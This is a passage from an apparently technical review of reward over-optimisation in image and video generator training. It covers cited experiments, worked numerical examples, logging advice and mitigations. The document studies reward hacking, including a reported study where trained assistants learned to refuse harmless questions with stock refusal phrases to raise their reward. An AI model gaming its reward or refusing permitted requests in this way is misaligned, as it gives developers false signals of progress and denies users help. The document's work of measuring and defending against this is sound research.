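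ByteDance also made its reward models much larger. Its image generator Seedream 2.0 used scorers based on CLIP. For Seedream 3.0, the company switched to vision-language models and increased their size from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters. The score is the probability that the model answers "yes" to a question about the image. This probability is differentiable, so it works with either training route. RewardDance, a later ByteDance paper, uses the same kind of score with models of up to 26 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues list RewardDance among the methods for reducing reward hacking.

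Other companies combine methods. Alibaba's 2025 Qwen-Image report describes using DPO for most of the preference training, because it takes less compute at scale, and GRPO for a smaller final refinement. For Qwen-Image-2.0 in 2026, described earlier, Alibaba relied mainly on GRPO with learned scorers. Tencent lists DPO for HunyuanImage 3.0, followed by both a GRPO variant and a method that uses the reward's gradient.

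LongCat-Video uses GRPO with separate rewards for picture quality, motion and the match to the prompt, building on the public models HPSv3 and VideoAlign. In a change that others could easily copy, the motion model scores the clips in black and white, so the generator can't raise its motion score by making the colours more attractive.

Alibaba describes a division much like NVIDIA's for its assistant Qwen3-Omni. Programs check answers to questions that have a definite solution, and other language models judge the rest. If a question depends on an image, the judge is a vision-language model.

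## How over-optimisation arises and how it shows

A reward model can rank almost every pair of ordinary samples correctly and still give its highest score to a bad one. Suppose an image generator has only three possible responses to the prompt "a violinist on stage":

| Response | True quality | Proxy reward | Share of the starting model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A natural-looking portrait | 0.9 | 0.62 | 29% |
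| A flat, slightly blurred portrait | 0.6 | 0.48 | 70% |
| A glossy portrait with one hand fused to the violin | 0.4 | 0.64 | 1% |

When two samples from this generator differ, 95% of the time they are the natural portrait and the blurred one. The reward model ranks that pair correctly but gets every pair with the fused hand wrong, so its accuracy on differing pairs of ordinary samples is 95%. Only about 2% of random pairs contain a fused hand, so annotators will have compared very few of them.

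Under the KL-penalised objective described earlier, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β). A smaller β means harder optimisation:

| β | Natural | Blurred | Fused hand | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29% | 70% | 1% | 0.522 | 0.685 |
| 0.1 | 61% | 36% | 3% | 0.570 | 0.778 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 2% | 6% | 0.618 | 0.863 |
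| 0.01 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.798 |
| 0.005 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 0.633 | 0.573 |

At first, optimisation has the effect the developer wants, because replacing blurred portraits with natural ones is the easiest way to raise the reward. Once the blurred portraits are gone, the only way to raise it further is to produce fused hands. As β falls from 0.03 to 0.005, true quality drops by 0.29 while the proxy reward rises by just 0.015, so someone watching only the reward would see slow, steady progress.

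*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes the general case. As β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs, which amplifies any mistake the reward model makes in scoring them.

Best-of-N sampling has the same problem, even though it doesn't train the generator. Keeping the highest-scoring of 8 images raises average quality to 0.84, but keeping the highest-scoring of 64 lowers it to 0.66, which is worse than picking one image at random. This happens because 47% of batches of 64 contain an image with a fused hand, and that image always gets the highest score.

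### The curves measured on text

Measuring this rise and fall with real people would take many judgements at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of text answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised language models against those reward models, and checked the results with the gold model.

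They define the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score, measured relative to the starting policy, followed a different formula for each method:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL weight. Roughly, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β is how fast that gain shrinks.

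For Best-of-N with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.5d, so the gold score peaks at d = 2, where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4. The KL divergence for Best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about 147 samples and the gain reaches zero at about 24 million. In this example, a developer could overshoot the peak by a fair margin and lose little.

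Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Over-optimisation was less severe with larger reward models and with more reward-model training data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed close to chance. Making the policy larger had little effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than Best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

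The curves reflect two different problems, one of which is noise. Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above the mean is then expected to be only 1 point above the mean in true quality. This kind of noise makes the real gains smaller than the scores suggest, but it can't make the curve turn down, because a higher score still means a better response on average.

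The other problem is the drift mentioned earlier, which takes the policy away from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason the curves fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation, that superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score where the training data was sparse. The fused hand is an example, because its kind of gloss went with quality in ordinary portraits.

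These results come from experiments on text that used a larger model, the gold model, in place of people. The gold model and the proxies came from the same family, so they may share blind spots that people would notice. If annotators choose answers that only look right, the gold model will reward those answers too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, up to 300,000, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

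√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with. Logarithms grow slowly, so ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the useful K. By the upper bound in their theory, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by about 10% if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, and by more if few are. This is again text with a model as the judge.

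### What image experiments have found since

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the closest equivalent for images in *DiT-Reward*. Their reward model reuses the network of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, instead of a vision-language model. They trained that generator with Flow-GRPO, once against their reward model and once against HPSv3. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated images for 2,048 prompts.

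The DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked. Visible faults appeared at around step 1,020 in both runs. Faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, meaningless detail built up, and images of different subjects drifted towards one style. Training with HPSv3 also raised saturation and contrast, while training with DiT-Reward produced muted colours and stray faces, although both reward models had learned from the same human choices. GPT-5's ratings of the HPSv3-trained generator averaged 7.18 over the run, slightly below the 7.29 it gave the generator before training.

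So the shape of the text curves does turn up in images. However, Yang and colleagues plotted it against training steps rather than KL divergence, and the judges were again models. It remains open whether the formulas themselves fit images. (Video generators can also collapse when the reward model scores latents, which the next section covers.)

Selecting images by score can produce an early form of the same conflict. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) reports a random search that used as much compute per prompt as generating 96 ordinary images. Selecting for an aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered the CLIP score, which measures the match with the prompt, from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting for the CLIP score raised it to 0.82 and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. These losses are small, and they don't always occur. In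 *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026), a nine-step search with any of eight scorers improved results across the measures, although each scorer did best on its own measure. A short search probably stops while quality is still rising.

Heavier optimisation also reduces variety. *WTF?!* (2026) describes image generators trained with different weights on the reward. Raising the weight from 10 to 40 increased the HPSv2 score by 0.023 and lowered two automatic measures of diversity by 0.022 and 0.013. (Whether people notice is a separate question, covered later.)

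Some of the apparent gain from training can come from the choice of judge. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared one image from the GenEval-trained Flow-GRPO model with the best of 16 from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, chosen by a vision-language model. People judged the trained model's images correct more often, by 5.5 percentage points in one check and 6.5 in another. On the images from the first check, the gap was about twice as large when measured with an object detector similar to the training reward, partly because the detector rejected correct images from the original model more often than correct images from the trained one. There was no gap when measured with a vision-language model similar to the one that chose the best of 16.

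The human labels also show that optimising a proxy can improve correctness. On prompts that specify where objects go, people judged a single image from the trained model correct for 92% of prompts. When they were given eight images per prompt from the original model, they found at least one correct image for only 52%. The labels covered correctness but not appearance, so the images may have become worse in other ways.

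In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight people judged the look of images from three generators without knowing which generator had made each one. All three had been trained with PickScore as the reward, and the paper's own method won 51.4% of the preferences. The paper takes this as a sign that its reward gains are more than over-optimisation. But the evaluators didn't see images from the starting model, so the paper's method may only have made the images worse by less than the other two did.

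### Janus-Pro under four rewards

The most detailed study of the symptoms is Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four reward settings:

- HPS, the Human Preference Score.
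- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- A fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt.
- HPS and the detector together.

Hong and colleagues tracked eight measures in each run, including the rewards themselves. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the measures of whether the image matched the prompt. In the smaller model, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching model improved the match but lowered the preference and quality scores. PickScore and two other general measures did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains.

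The images changed to suit each reward. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. The detector and the prompt-matching model led to plain scenes with one object in the middle, which are presumably easy to check. Adding the detector to HPS didn't remove the garish colours.

Malformed objects appeared under all four settings. Rackets were bent in impossible ways, people had extra limbs, and one image joined a human body to a bear's head. A detector can find a racket whether or not its frame is bent, so a reward based on it does not discourage the distortion.

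To check whether reward models can detect such faults at all, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair answered the same prompt, but human judgement had marked one as having artefacts and the other as clean. A reward model earned one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie:

| Scorer | Accuracy | Clean image scored higher | Faulty image scored higher | Tied |
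|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so HPS is no better than guessing. The aesthetic score is probably worse than guessing, so training on it would tend to encourage artefacts. Grounding DINO ties on 71% of pairs, though when its scores differ, the clean image gets the higher one 78% of the time. A tie gives GRPO no signal favouring either image, so faults can spread if something else about them raises the reward.

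### ArtifactReward

The last row of the table is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. ArtifactReward is an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen question about artefacts. The score is the probability that it answers "no":

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The researchers refined the question they put to the model without changing its weights. They began by asking whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts, and used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording. In each round, a language model looked at the images the model had misjudged and suggested new wordings, and those that best separated images with artefacts from images without them went on to the next round. One resulting version includes instructions to look for odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

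For a prompt asking for a bird above a pair of scissors, HPS scored the malformed image slightly higher than the clean one (0.299 against 0.280), and the detector gave both the maximum score. ArtifactReward gave the malformed image 0.48 and the clean one 0.84. ArtifactReward's overall accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat inflated, because the paper doesn't report keeping the test pairs separate from the images used to tune the question.

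Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each reward. GPT-4o judged the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. These are its scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | | 0.553 | |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
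| Detector | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HPS and detector | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |

The HPS row is the clearest evidence of over-optimisation in the paper. Training on HPS alone made the images more attractive but less realistic, and their prompt-matching score fell slightly, from 0.434 to 0.416.

Training the 1-billion-parameter model on HPS alone, however, raised all three scores that GPT-4o gave its images, with realism rising from 0.355 to 0.452. This smaller model started from a low level, so better-looking images may have helped its scores more than artefacts hurt them. A reward can therefore cause recognisable hacking and still improve the model overall, at least by GPT-4o's scores.

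Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in all ten comparisons, which cover both model sizes and a fifth reward mixture from earlier work. Aesthetic scores fell in seven and rose in three, though two of those rises were tiny. Hong and colleagues attribute the falls to less exaggerated colour, which is plausible. But GPT-4o's aesthetic score may also favour saturated images, so it's hard to say whether the images got worse.

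No human raters compared the trained generators. The judges were GPT-4o and, on two other benchmarks, fine-tuned multimodal models. ArtifactReward also helped in nearly every case on those two benchmarks. Like ArtifactReward, all of these judges are multimodal language models, so they may miss some of the same faults. A small human comparison of the HPS-trained model with and without ArtifactReward would resolve most of this uncertainty.

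### Assistants that learn to refuse

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that must decide whether to answer a question about an image or refuse it as unsafe. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, first with supervised learning and then with GRPO. All the rewards were automated, so the study is about optimising imperfect rewards in general, not reward models trained on human choices.

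The simplest reward, which they call outcome-only, looks for stock phrases of refusal such as "I cannot":

| Type of question | Refusal | Any other reply |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Yao and colleagues deliberately made this reward lopsided. If the assistant can't tell whether a question counts as risky or harmless, refusing gives a higher average reward when the chance that it counts as risky exceeds one in three.

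The reward also does not depend on the reply's content. It subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 to any reply longer than five words, so a six-word reply to a harmless question scores 1.54 and a 100-word explanation scores 0.60, even if the short reply is useless.

A second, answer-aware reward gives less weight to refusing and adds up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer. A 100-word explanation that covers half the reference words now scores 1.72, while a six-word reply that covers 4% of them scores 1.14. A third, evidence-aware reward also adds points for naming things that are in the image and subtracts points for words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of the image's contents.

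A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results on 320 clear-cut questions. Yao and colleagues report four measures:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of answers that the judge classifies as hacking, for example because they refuse a harmless question or ignore the image.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counted only among questions where reinforcement learning raised the training reward.
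- The reward–oracle gap is the average change in the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- The worse rate is the share of answers that the judge scores lower than the answers from before reinforcement learning.

Suppose 25 of 100 answers are hacks, and the reward rose on 60 of the questions, including 21 with hacked answers. The hacking rate is 25%, but the newly rewarded failure rate is 21 of 60, or 35%, so hacks are overrepresented among the answers whose reward rose. Yao and colleagues found this pattern at both 2 and 32 billion parameters, under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures. The measure doesn't quite prove that, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer to the same question was already a hack.

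The hacking rate fell with model size and with the better reward (in per cent):

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

The 32-billion-parameter model does fairly well on that measure even with the outcome-only reward, but 54.9% of its answers were worse than before reinforcement learning, and its average score fell by 0.64 points. Many of these answers must have become somewhat worse without being bad enough to count as hacks, which a penalty on length would tend to cause. With the answer-aware reward, the average rose by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of answers still got worse.

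Including ambiguous questions in training and testing raised the outcome-only hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% in the smallest model. This is unsurprising, because the reward favours refusing every ambiguous question.

The evidence-aware reward did slightly worse than the answer-aware one at all four sizes, but by only 7 to 11 answers out of 320 each time. A reply can gain points by listing objects, as in a refusal that adds "the image contains knives".

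Yao and colleagues blame the unreliable word check, because rewarding visual evidence lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5% when a vision-language model did the checking. That comparison isn't clean, because it comes from questions about charts rather than safety, and the model that supplied the reward was also the judge. The chart questions do show that a reward can rise sharply with little gain in accuracy. When the reward covered only the format of the answer, it rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to 1.1 times.

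In a separate stress test, the reward gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal and deducted 1 point for most other replies. Hacking rates ended at 48% to 53% for GRPO, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable. But GRPO also raised the reward most slowly, so it might have reached similar hacking rates with more training.

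The judge again limits what readers can conclude from these numbers. It belongs to the same family as the models it judged, its instructions named short, templated refusals as a sign of hacking, and no human panel checked its verdicts.

### What to log during a run

A rising reward looks the same whether the policy is improving or exploiting a fault. A developer should therefore generate responses to a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, with the same starting noise for images, and record more than the reward:

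| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| An outside score that plays no part in training | It stalls or falls while the reward rises |
| Average saturation, contrast and brightness of images | A steady drift across unrelated prompts |
| Hands, faces and object shapes in the highest-scoring images | More faults than in randomly chosen images |
| Visual differences between images | Images become more alike |
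| Spread of raw rewards within each group | It shrinks to the size of the scorer's own error |
| Refusals of harmless questions | The rate rises |
| Length and opening words of text answers | Many answers become very short or start the same way |
| Bad answers among those with a higher reward than before | They are more common there than among all answers |

The outside score has to measure something different from the reward. When Janus-Pro was trained on HPS, its aesthetic score also rose, so a developer checking only that score would have missed the problem, while a measure of prompt match would have revealed it. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) takes this approach, with an aesthetic score as the reward and CLIP's prompt-match score and ImageReward as outside scores.

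The same paper measures variety with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. It averages this difference across all images, and separately across images for the same prompt. If only the same-prompt average falls, the images for each prompt are becoming less varied. If the overall average falls too, images for different prompts are probably converging on a single style, as happened late in the DiT-Reward experiment.

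The spread of rewards matters because GRPO magnifies small differences. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) notes that CLIP and HPS-v2.1 often give nearly identical scores to all the images for a prompt, so training optimises for trivial differences. A developer can estimate the scorer's error by making an imperceptible change to an image, such as shifting it by one pixel, and scoring it again. If the score changes by as much as scores differ within a group of images, the updates are mostly noise.

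Yao and colleagues count a text reply as a template refusal if it has at most 20 tokens and contains a stock phrase. This check takes almost no compute and can run on every batch. It won't catch a long answer that describes things not in the picture, so the developer should also repeat the earlier wrong-image test on some of the new answers.

Someone should also look at the outputs, starting with the highest-scoring ones. In the violinist example, a random sample of 20 images at β = 0.03 would miss the fused hand more than a quarter of the time, but sorting a few hundred images by reward would put images with that flaw at the top.

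## Limiting over-optimisation

A developer who sees these warning signs can restrict how the policy changes, make the reward harder to exploit, or retrain the reward model as the policy changes. The easiest remedies mostly delay the damage, which is often enough if someone stops the run in time.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The KL penalty is the standard restriction. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use its exact solution to show why it can't repair a wrong reward. Under the best policy, the probabilities of any two responses x₁ and x₂ have the ratio

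p(x₁) / p(x₂) = (π₀(x₁) / π₀(x₂)) × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β)

In the violinist example, the fused hand scores 0.02 higher than the natural portrait. Training multiplies the ratio of fused hands to natural portraits by 1.2 at β = 0.1, by 1.9 at β = 0.03, and by 55 at β = 0.005. A larger β makes this increase smaller, but the worse image becomes more common relative to the better one at every setting.

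Too large a penalty weight β also prevents useful changes. With β = 1, 67% of the portraits stay blurred, and average true quality rises only from 0.685 to 0.694, whereas it reaches 0.863 with β = 0.03. He and colleagues add that the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the starting model, until it can outweigh the reward. It also discourages good images that the starting model rarely produced.

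Early stopping leaves the objective alone and ends the run when a held-out evaluator's scores start to fall. Pan and colleagues trained an image generator, FLUX.2-klein, with DiffusionNFT on PickScore, and scored three checkpoints with a detector of AI-generated images:

| Iteration | PickScore (the reward) | Realism, by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.898 | 0.259 |
| 180 | 0.901 | 0.252 |
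| 200 | 0.905 | 0.240 |

Stopping at iteration 160 would have avoided this loss of realism while giving up about 7% of the total PickScore gain. But a vision-language model's quality ratings barely changed between the same checkpoints, so the stopping point depends on the evaluator.

Early stopping requires little extra work beyond generating and scoring the test images, but it stops the good changes along with the bad. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) warn in *GRPO-Guard* that it can leave the policy undertrained. The developer also needs fresh prompts for the final test, because the best of many checkpoints will tend to look better than it is on the prompts used to select it.

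### Restrictions with a narrower target

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images with suspicious scores. Two small extra scorers, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, rate every image in the batch. For each scorer, an image's win rate is the share of the other images that it beats, and

suspicion = win rate on the training reward − average win rate on the extra scorers

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but an average of only 45% on the extra scorers (40% on one and 50% on the other) gets a score of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. He and colleagues report that penalising the most suspicious 10% or so of images is enough to prevent reward hacking, and the extra scorers take little compute. But the method can't catch a fault that all the scorers reward. This makes the aesthetic predictor a questionable choice, since an aesthetic score was the worst at spotting artefacts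 in the test by Hong and colleagues.

GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. With an ordinary KL penalty, this would undo the protection. If each round of training reached its optimum, 20 rounds at β = 0.1 would produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.005, the setting that gave 65% fused hands. The selective penalty therefore has to catch bad images in every round. (A third part of GARDO gives extra reinforcement to good images that differ from the rest, to preserve variety.)

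GRPO-Guard repairs a restriction that Flow-GRPO already has, the limit on the ratio between a step's new and old probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that this limit is lopsided in flow models. If an update moves a step's average by d, and the sampler adds noise of size s, the logarithm of the ratio has an average of

−d² / (2s²)

which is always negative. With d = 0.02 and s = 0.10, it is −0.02, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.98. If the allowed range is 0.95 to 1.05, the ratio for a good image can rise by 0.07 before the limit takes effect, but the ratio for a bad image can fall by only 0.03. With s = 0.05, the typical ratio is 0.92, already outside the range. So training over-reinforces some images, and the size of the imbalance varies from step to step.

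GRPO-Guard removes this bias, puts the ratios for all steps on a similar scale, and evens out the gradients so that low-noise steps don't dominate. Wang and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. They report that the reward rose about as fast as without a KL penalty, while a separate "gold" score stayed steady instead of falling. The correction needs little extra compute, so there is little reason to leave it out. It doesn't change which images the reward favours, though, so a long enough run can still produce images with flaws such as fused hands.

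NormGuard, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, targets the harsh look of many over-optimised images. A KL penalty on a flow model usually measures the squared difference between the new and old velocities, so it treats all changes of the same size alike. Pan and colleagues found that training made the velocities in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 5% to 15% longer, whether they used DiffusionNFT, DPO or a related method called AWM. Their penalty applies only to the extra length:

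penalty = λ × max(0, (|v|² − |v₀|²) / |v₀|²)

where v₀ is the starting model's velocity and λ sets the strength. Making a velocity 10% longer costs 0.21λ. Turning it by 6 degrees moves it about as far but costs nothing.

By one calculation, velocities that are 10% longer raise the mean square of the finished latent by about 20%, which appears as excess contrast and over-sharpened edges. Shortening the velocities after training didn't fix the images, apparently because the rest of the network had adapted to the longer ones.

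Pan and colleagues compared generators trained with and without NormGuard in seven settings, and two AI judges preferred the NormGuard images in all seven. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with DiffusionNFT on PickScore, GPT-4.1 preferred the NormGuard images by 67% to 30%, while the reward was almost unchanged (0.866 against 0.869). In the FLUX.2 run, NormGuard reached a realism score of 0.274 at iteration 200, higher than the scores of all three checkpoints without it. Adding NormGuard to a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 also raised realism, from 0.256 to 0.329, and lowered PickScore from 0.903 to 0.899.

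No people judged these images, and the win rates compare two trained generators, so they don't show that either is better than the starting model. Pan and colleagues also exclude Flow-GRPO from their analysis because its loss works differently. NormGuard is worth trying against garish contrast, but it may not prevent errors such as a sixth finger, which can appear without longer velocities.

### Asking several reward models

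An ensemble of reward models makes the reward harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this on text models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five reward models score a natural portrait at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. One of them wrongly gives a fused hand 5.0, and the others give it 1.5:

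| Combined score | Natural portrait | Fused hand |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Lowest | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The mean still rewards the fused hand, because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. The other two methods favour the natural portrait.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge and flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. In Best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, taking the ensemble's lowest score and penalising variance both prevented over-optimisation, but taking the mean did not. In reinforcement learning, the two successful methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, and performance suffered significantly. A much weaker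 KL penalty can therefore be enough with an ensemble, but this requires running five reward models on every response.

An ensemble only helps if its reward models make different mistakes. If all five give the image with the fused hand a score of 2.3, the variance is zero and every method in the table ranks that image higher. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in text models but didn't eliminate it, because all the members had similar error patterns. Ensembles whose members started from different pretraining runs worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

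Image scorers are likely to have the same trouble. The two reward models in the DiT-Reward experiment had learned from the same human choices. Combining them might cancel their opposite colour drifts, but probably not the stiff, front-facing subjects that both produced. Removing a shared fault takes a reward that detects it, as ArtifactReward does for malformed objects, or new training data that includes it. (Larger reward models such as RewardDance may help, but He and colleagues note that they can still misjudge unfamiliar images.)

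### Limits for each prompt and smoother rewards

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a separate target for each prompt instead of adding several rewards into one total. Before training, they generate 50 images for each prompt and score them with several reward models. They keep every image that isn't dominated, meaning that no other image is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. These images form the Pareto frontier.

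Suppose three images score (0.8, 0.5), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4) on two rewards. The first two form the frontier, and the second dominates the third. Training pushes the scores of dominated images towards the frontier. Optimal transport matches dominated images to frontier points by minimising the total squared distance.

Ba and colleagues argue that reward hacking arises when developers use one target for every prompt, because prompts differ in how high an image can score without hacking. The loss they criticise is a constant minus the reward, and changing the constant wouldn't help because it has no effect on the gradient. Their method adds a stopping point, since the loss shrinks as an image's scores approach the frontier. In a later stage they rebuild the frontier from the generator's latest images, so the target can rise again.

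The system also drops unreliable reward models. GPT-4o inspects images at fixed intervals, and if it finds early signs of collapse, the system removes the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test images. In the main experiment, the system dropped CLIP and HPS and kept two reward models that were more accurate.

Ten people then compared the results and preferred the trained generator's images to those of the starting model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, in 76% of comparisons. The "near 80%" in the abstract is the best of seven such results. The win rate was only 61% against a generator trained on the single best reward. The paper describes 300 prompts, but all seven percentages match whole numbers of wins out of 93, so each result may rest on only 93 comparisons. That many would still show a clear improvement on the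 starting model, but the 61% would be barely distinguishable from a tie.

Building the frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the total training time, and each training step took 3% longer. The method also needs differentiable rewards.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) introduces RSA-FT to address exploitable reward gradients. For example, a barely visible texture might raise an image's score from 0.6 to 0.9, but the score would return to 0.6 if the texture changed slightly. An ordinary gradient leads the generator to that narrow peak. RSA-FT flattens the reward with respect to small changes in both the image and the generator's weights, so an isolated peak has less influence. It works with methods that backpropagate the reward, including ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp.

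Kim and Sim trained on HPSv2 and evaluated mainly with HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, so their results are weak evidence about what people would see. Smoothing also can't correct a reward model's broad preferences. If the model generally gives saturated images higher scores, slightly changing a saturated image will barely lower that image's score.

### Reward models that read latents

Most image and video reward models score pixels, so the decoder must first convert each latent into pixels. A latent reward model scores the latent directly. It usually reuses part of a diffusion or flow model, which can already process noisy latents.

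*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built a reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and about 800,000 preference pairs. The model averaged 71.5% accuracy on four image preference tests, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3. In ReFL training at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it reduced peak memory by 51% and the computation for scoring by 71%. However, it only works with generators that use the same latent space.

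*CORE* (Su, Han et al., 2026) explains why generators quickly exploit rewards computed on noisy latents. A small change to any number in the latent can affect the score without passing through the decoder. The gradient also travels back through only one denoising step. In the paper's system, the reward model shares a network with the generator, so training the generator changes the features that determine the score. The first signs of exploitation are easy to miss because nobody looks at noisy latents.

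Liu and colleagues saw over-optimisation in long runs with a faster version of Flow-GRPO. PickScore, which they kept out of training, at first rose with the reward, then stalled or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts hadn't asked for any, and drifting towards anime when the prompt didn't specify a realistic style. A KL penalty, tighter limits on the probability ratio and an added pretraining loss all delayed these problems but didn't remove them.

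### Retraining the reward model during the run

Su and colleagues first trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, an open video generator, against a fixed latent reward model. Without further restrictions, the videos blurred by step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Adding the generator's ordinary training loss on existing videos slowed this down:

| Step | Reward | Motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
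| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The last three columns come from VBench, an automatic benchmark. The motion score is the percentage of clips with noticeable movement, and its drop means that only 20 of the 72 test clips had noticeable movement, down from 49. Subject consistency rose because a subject that never moves is easy to keep consistent, so a developer who used subject consistency for early stopping would have let the run continue.

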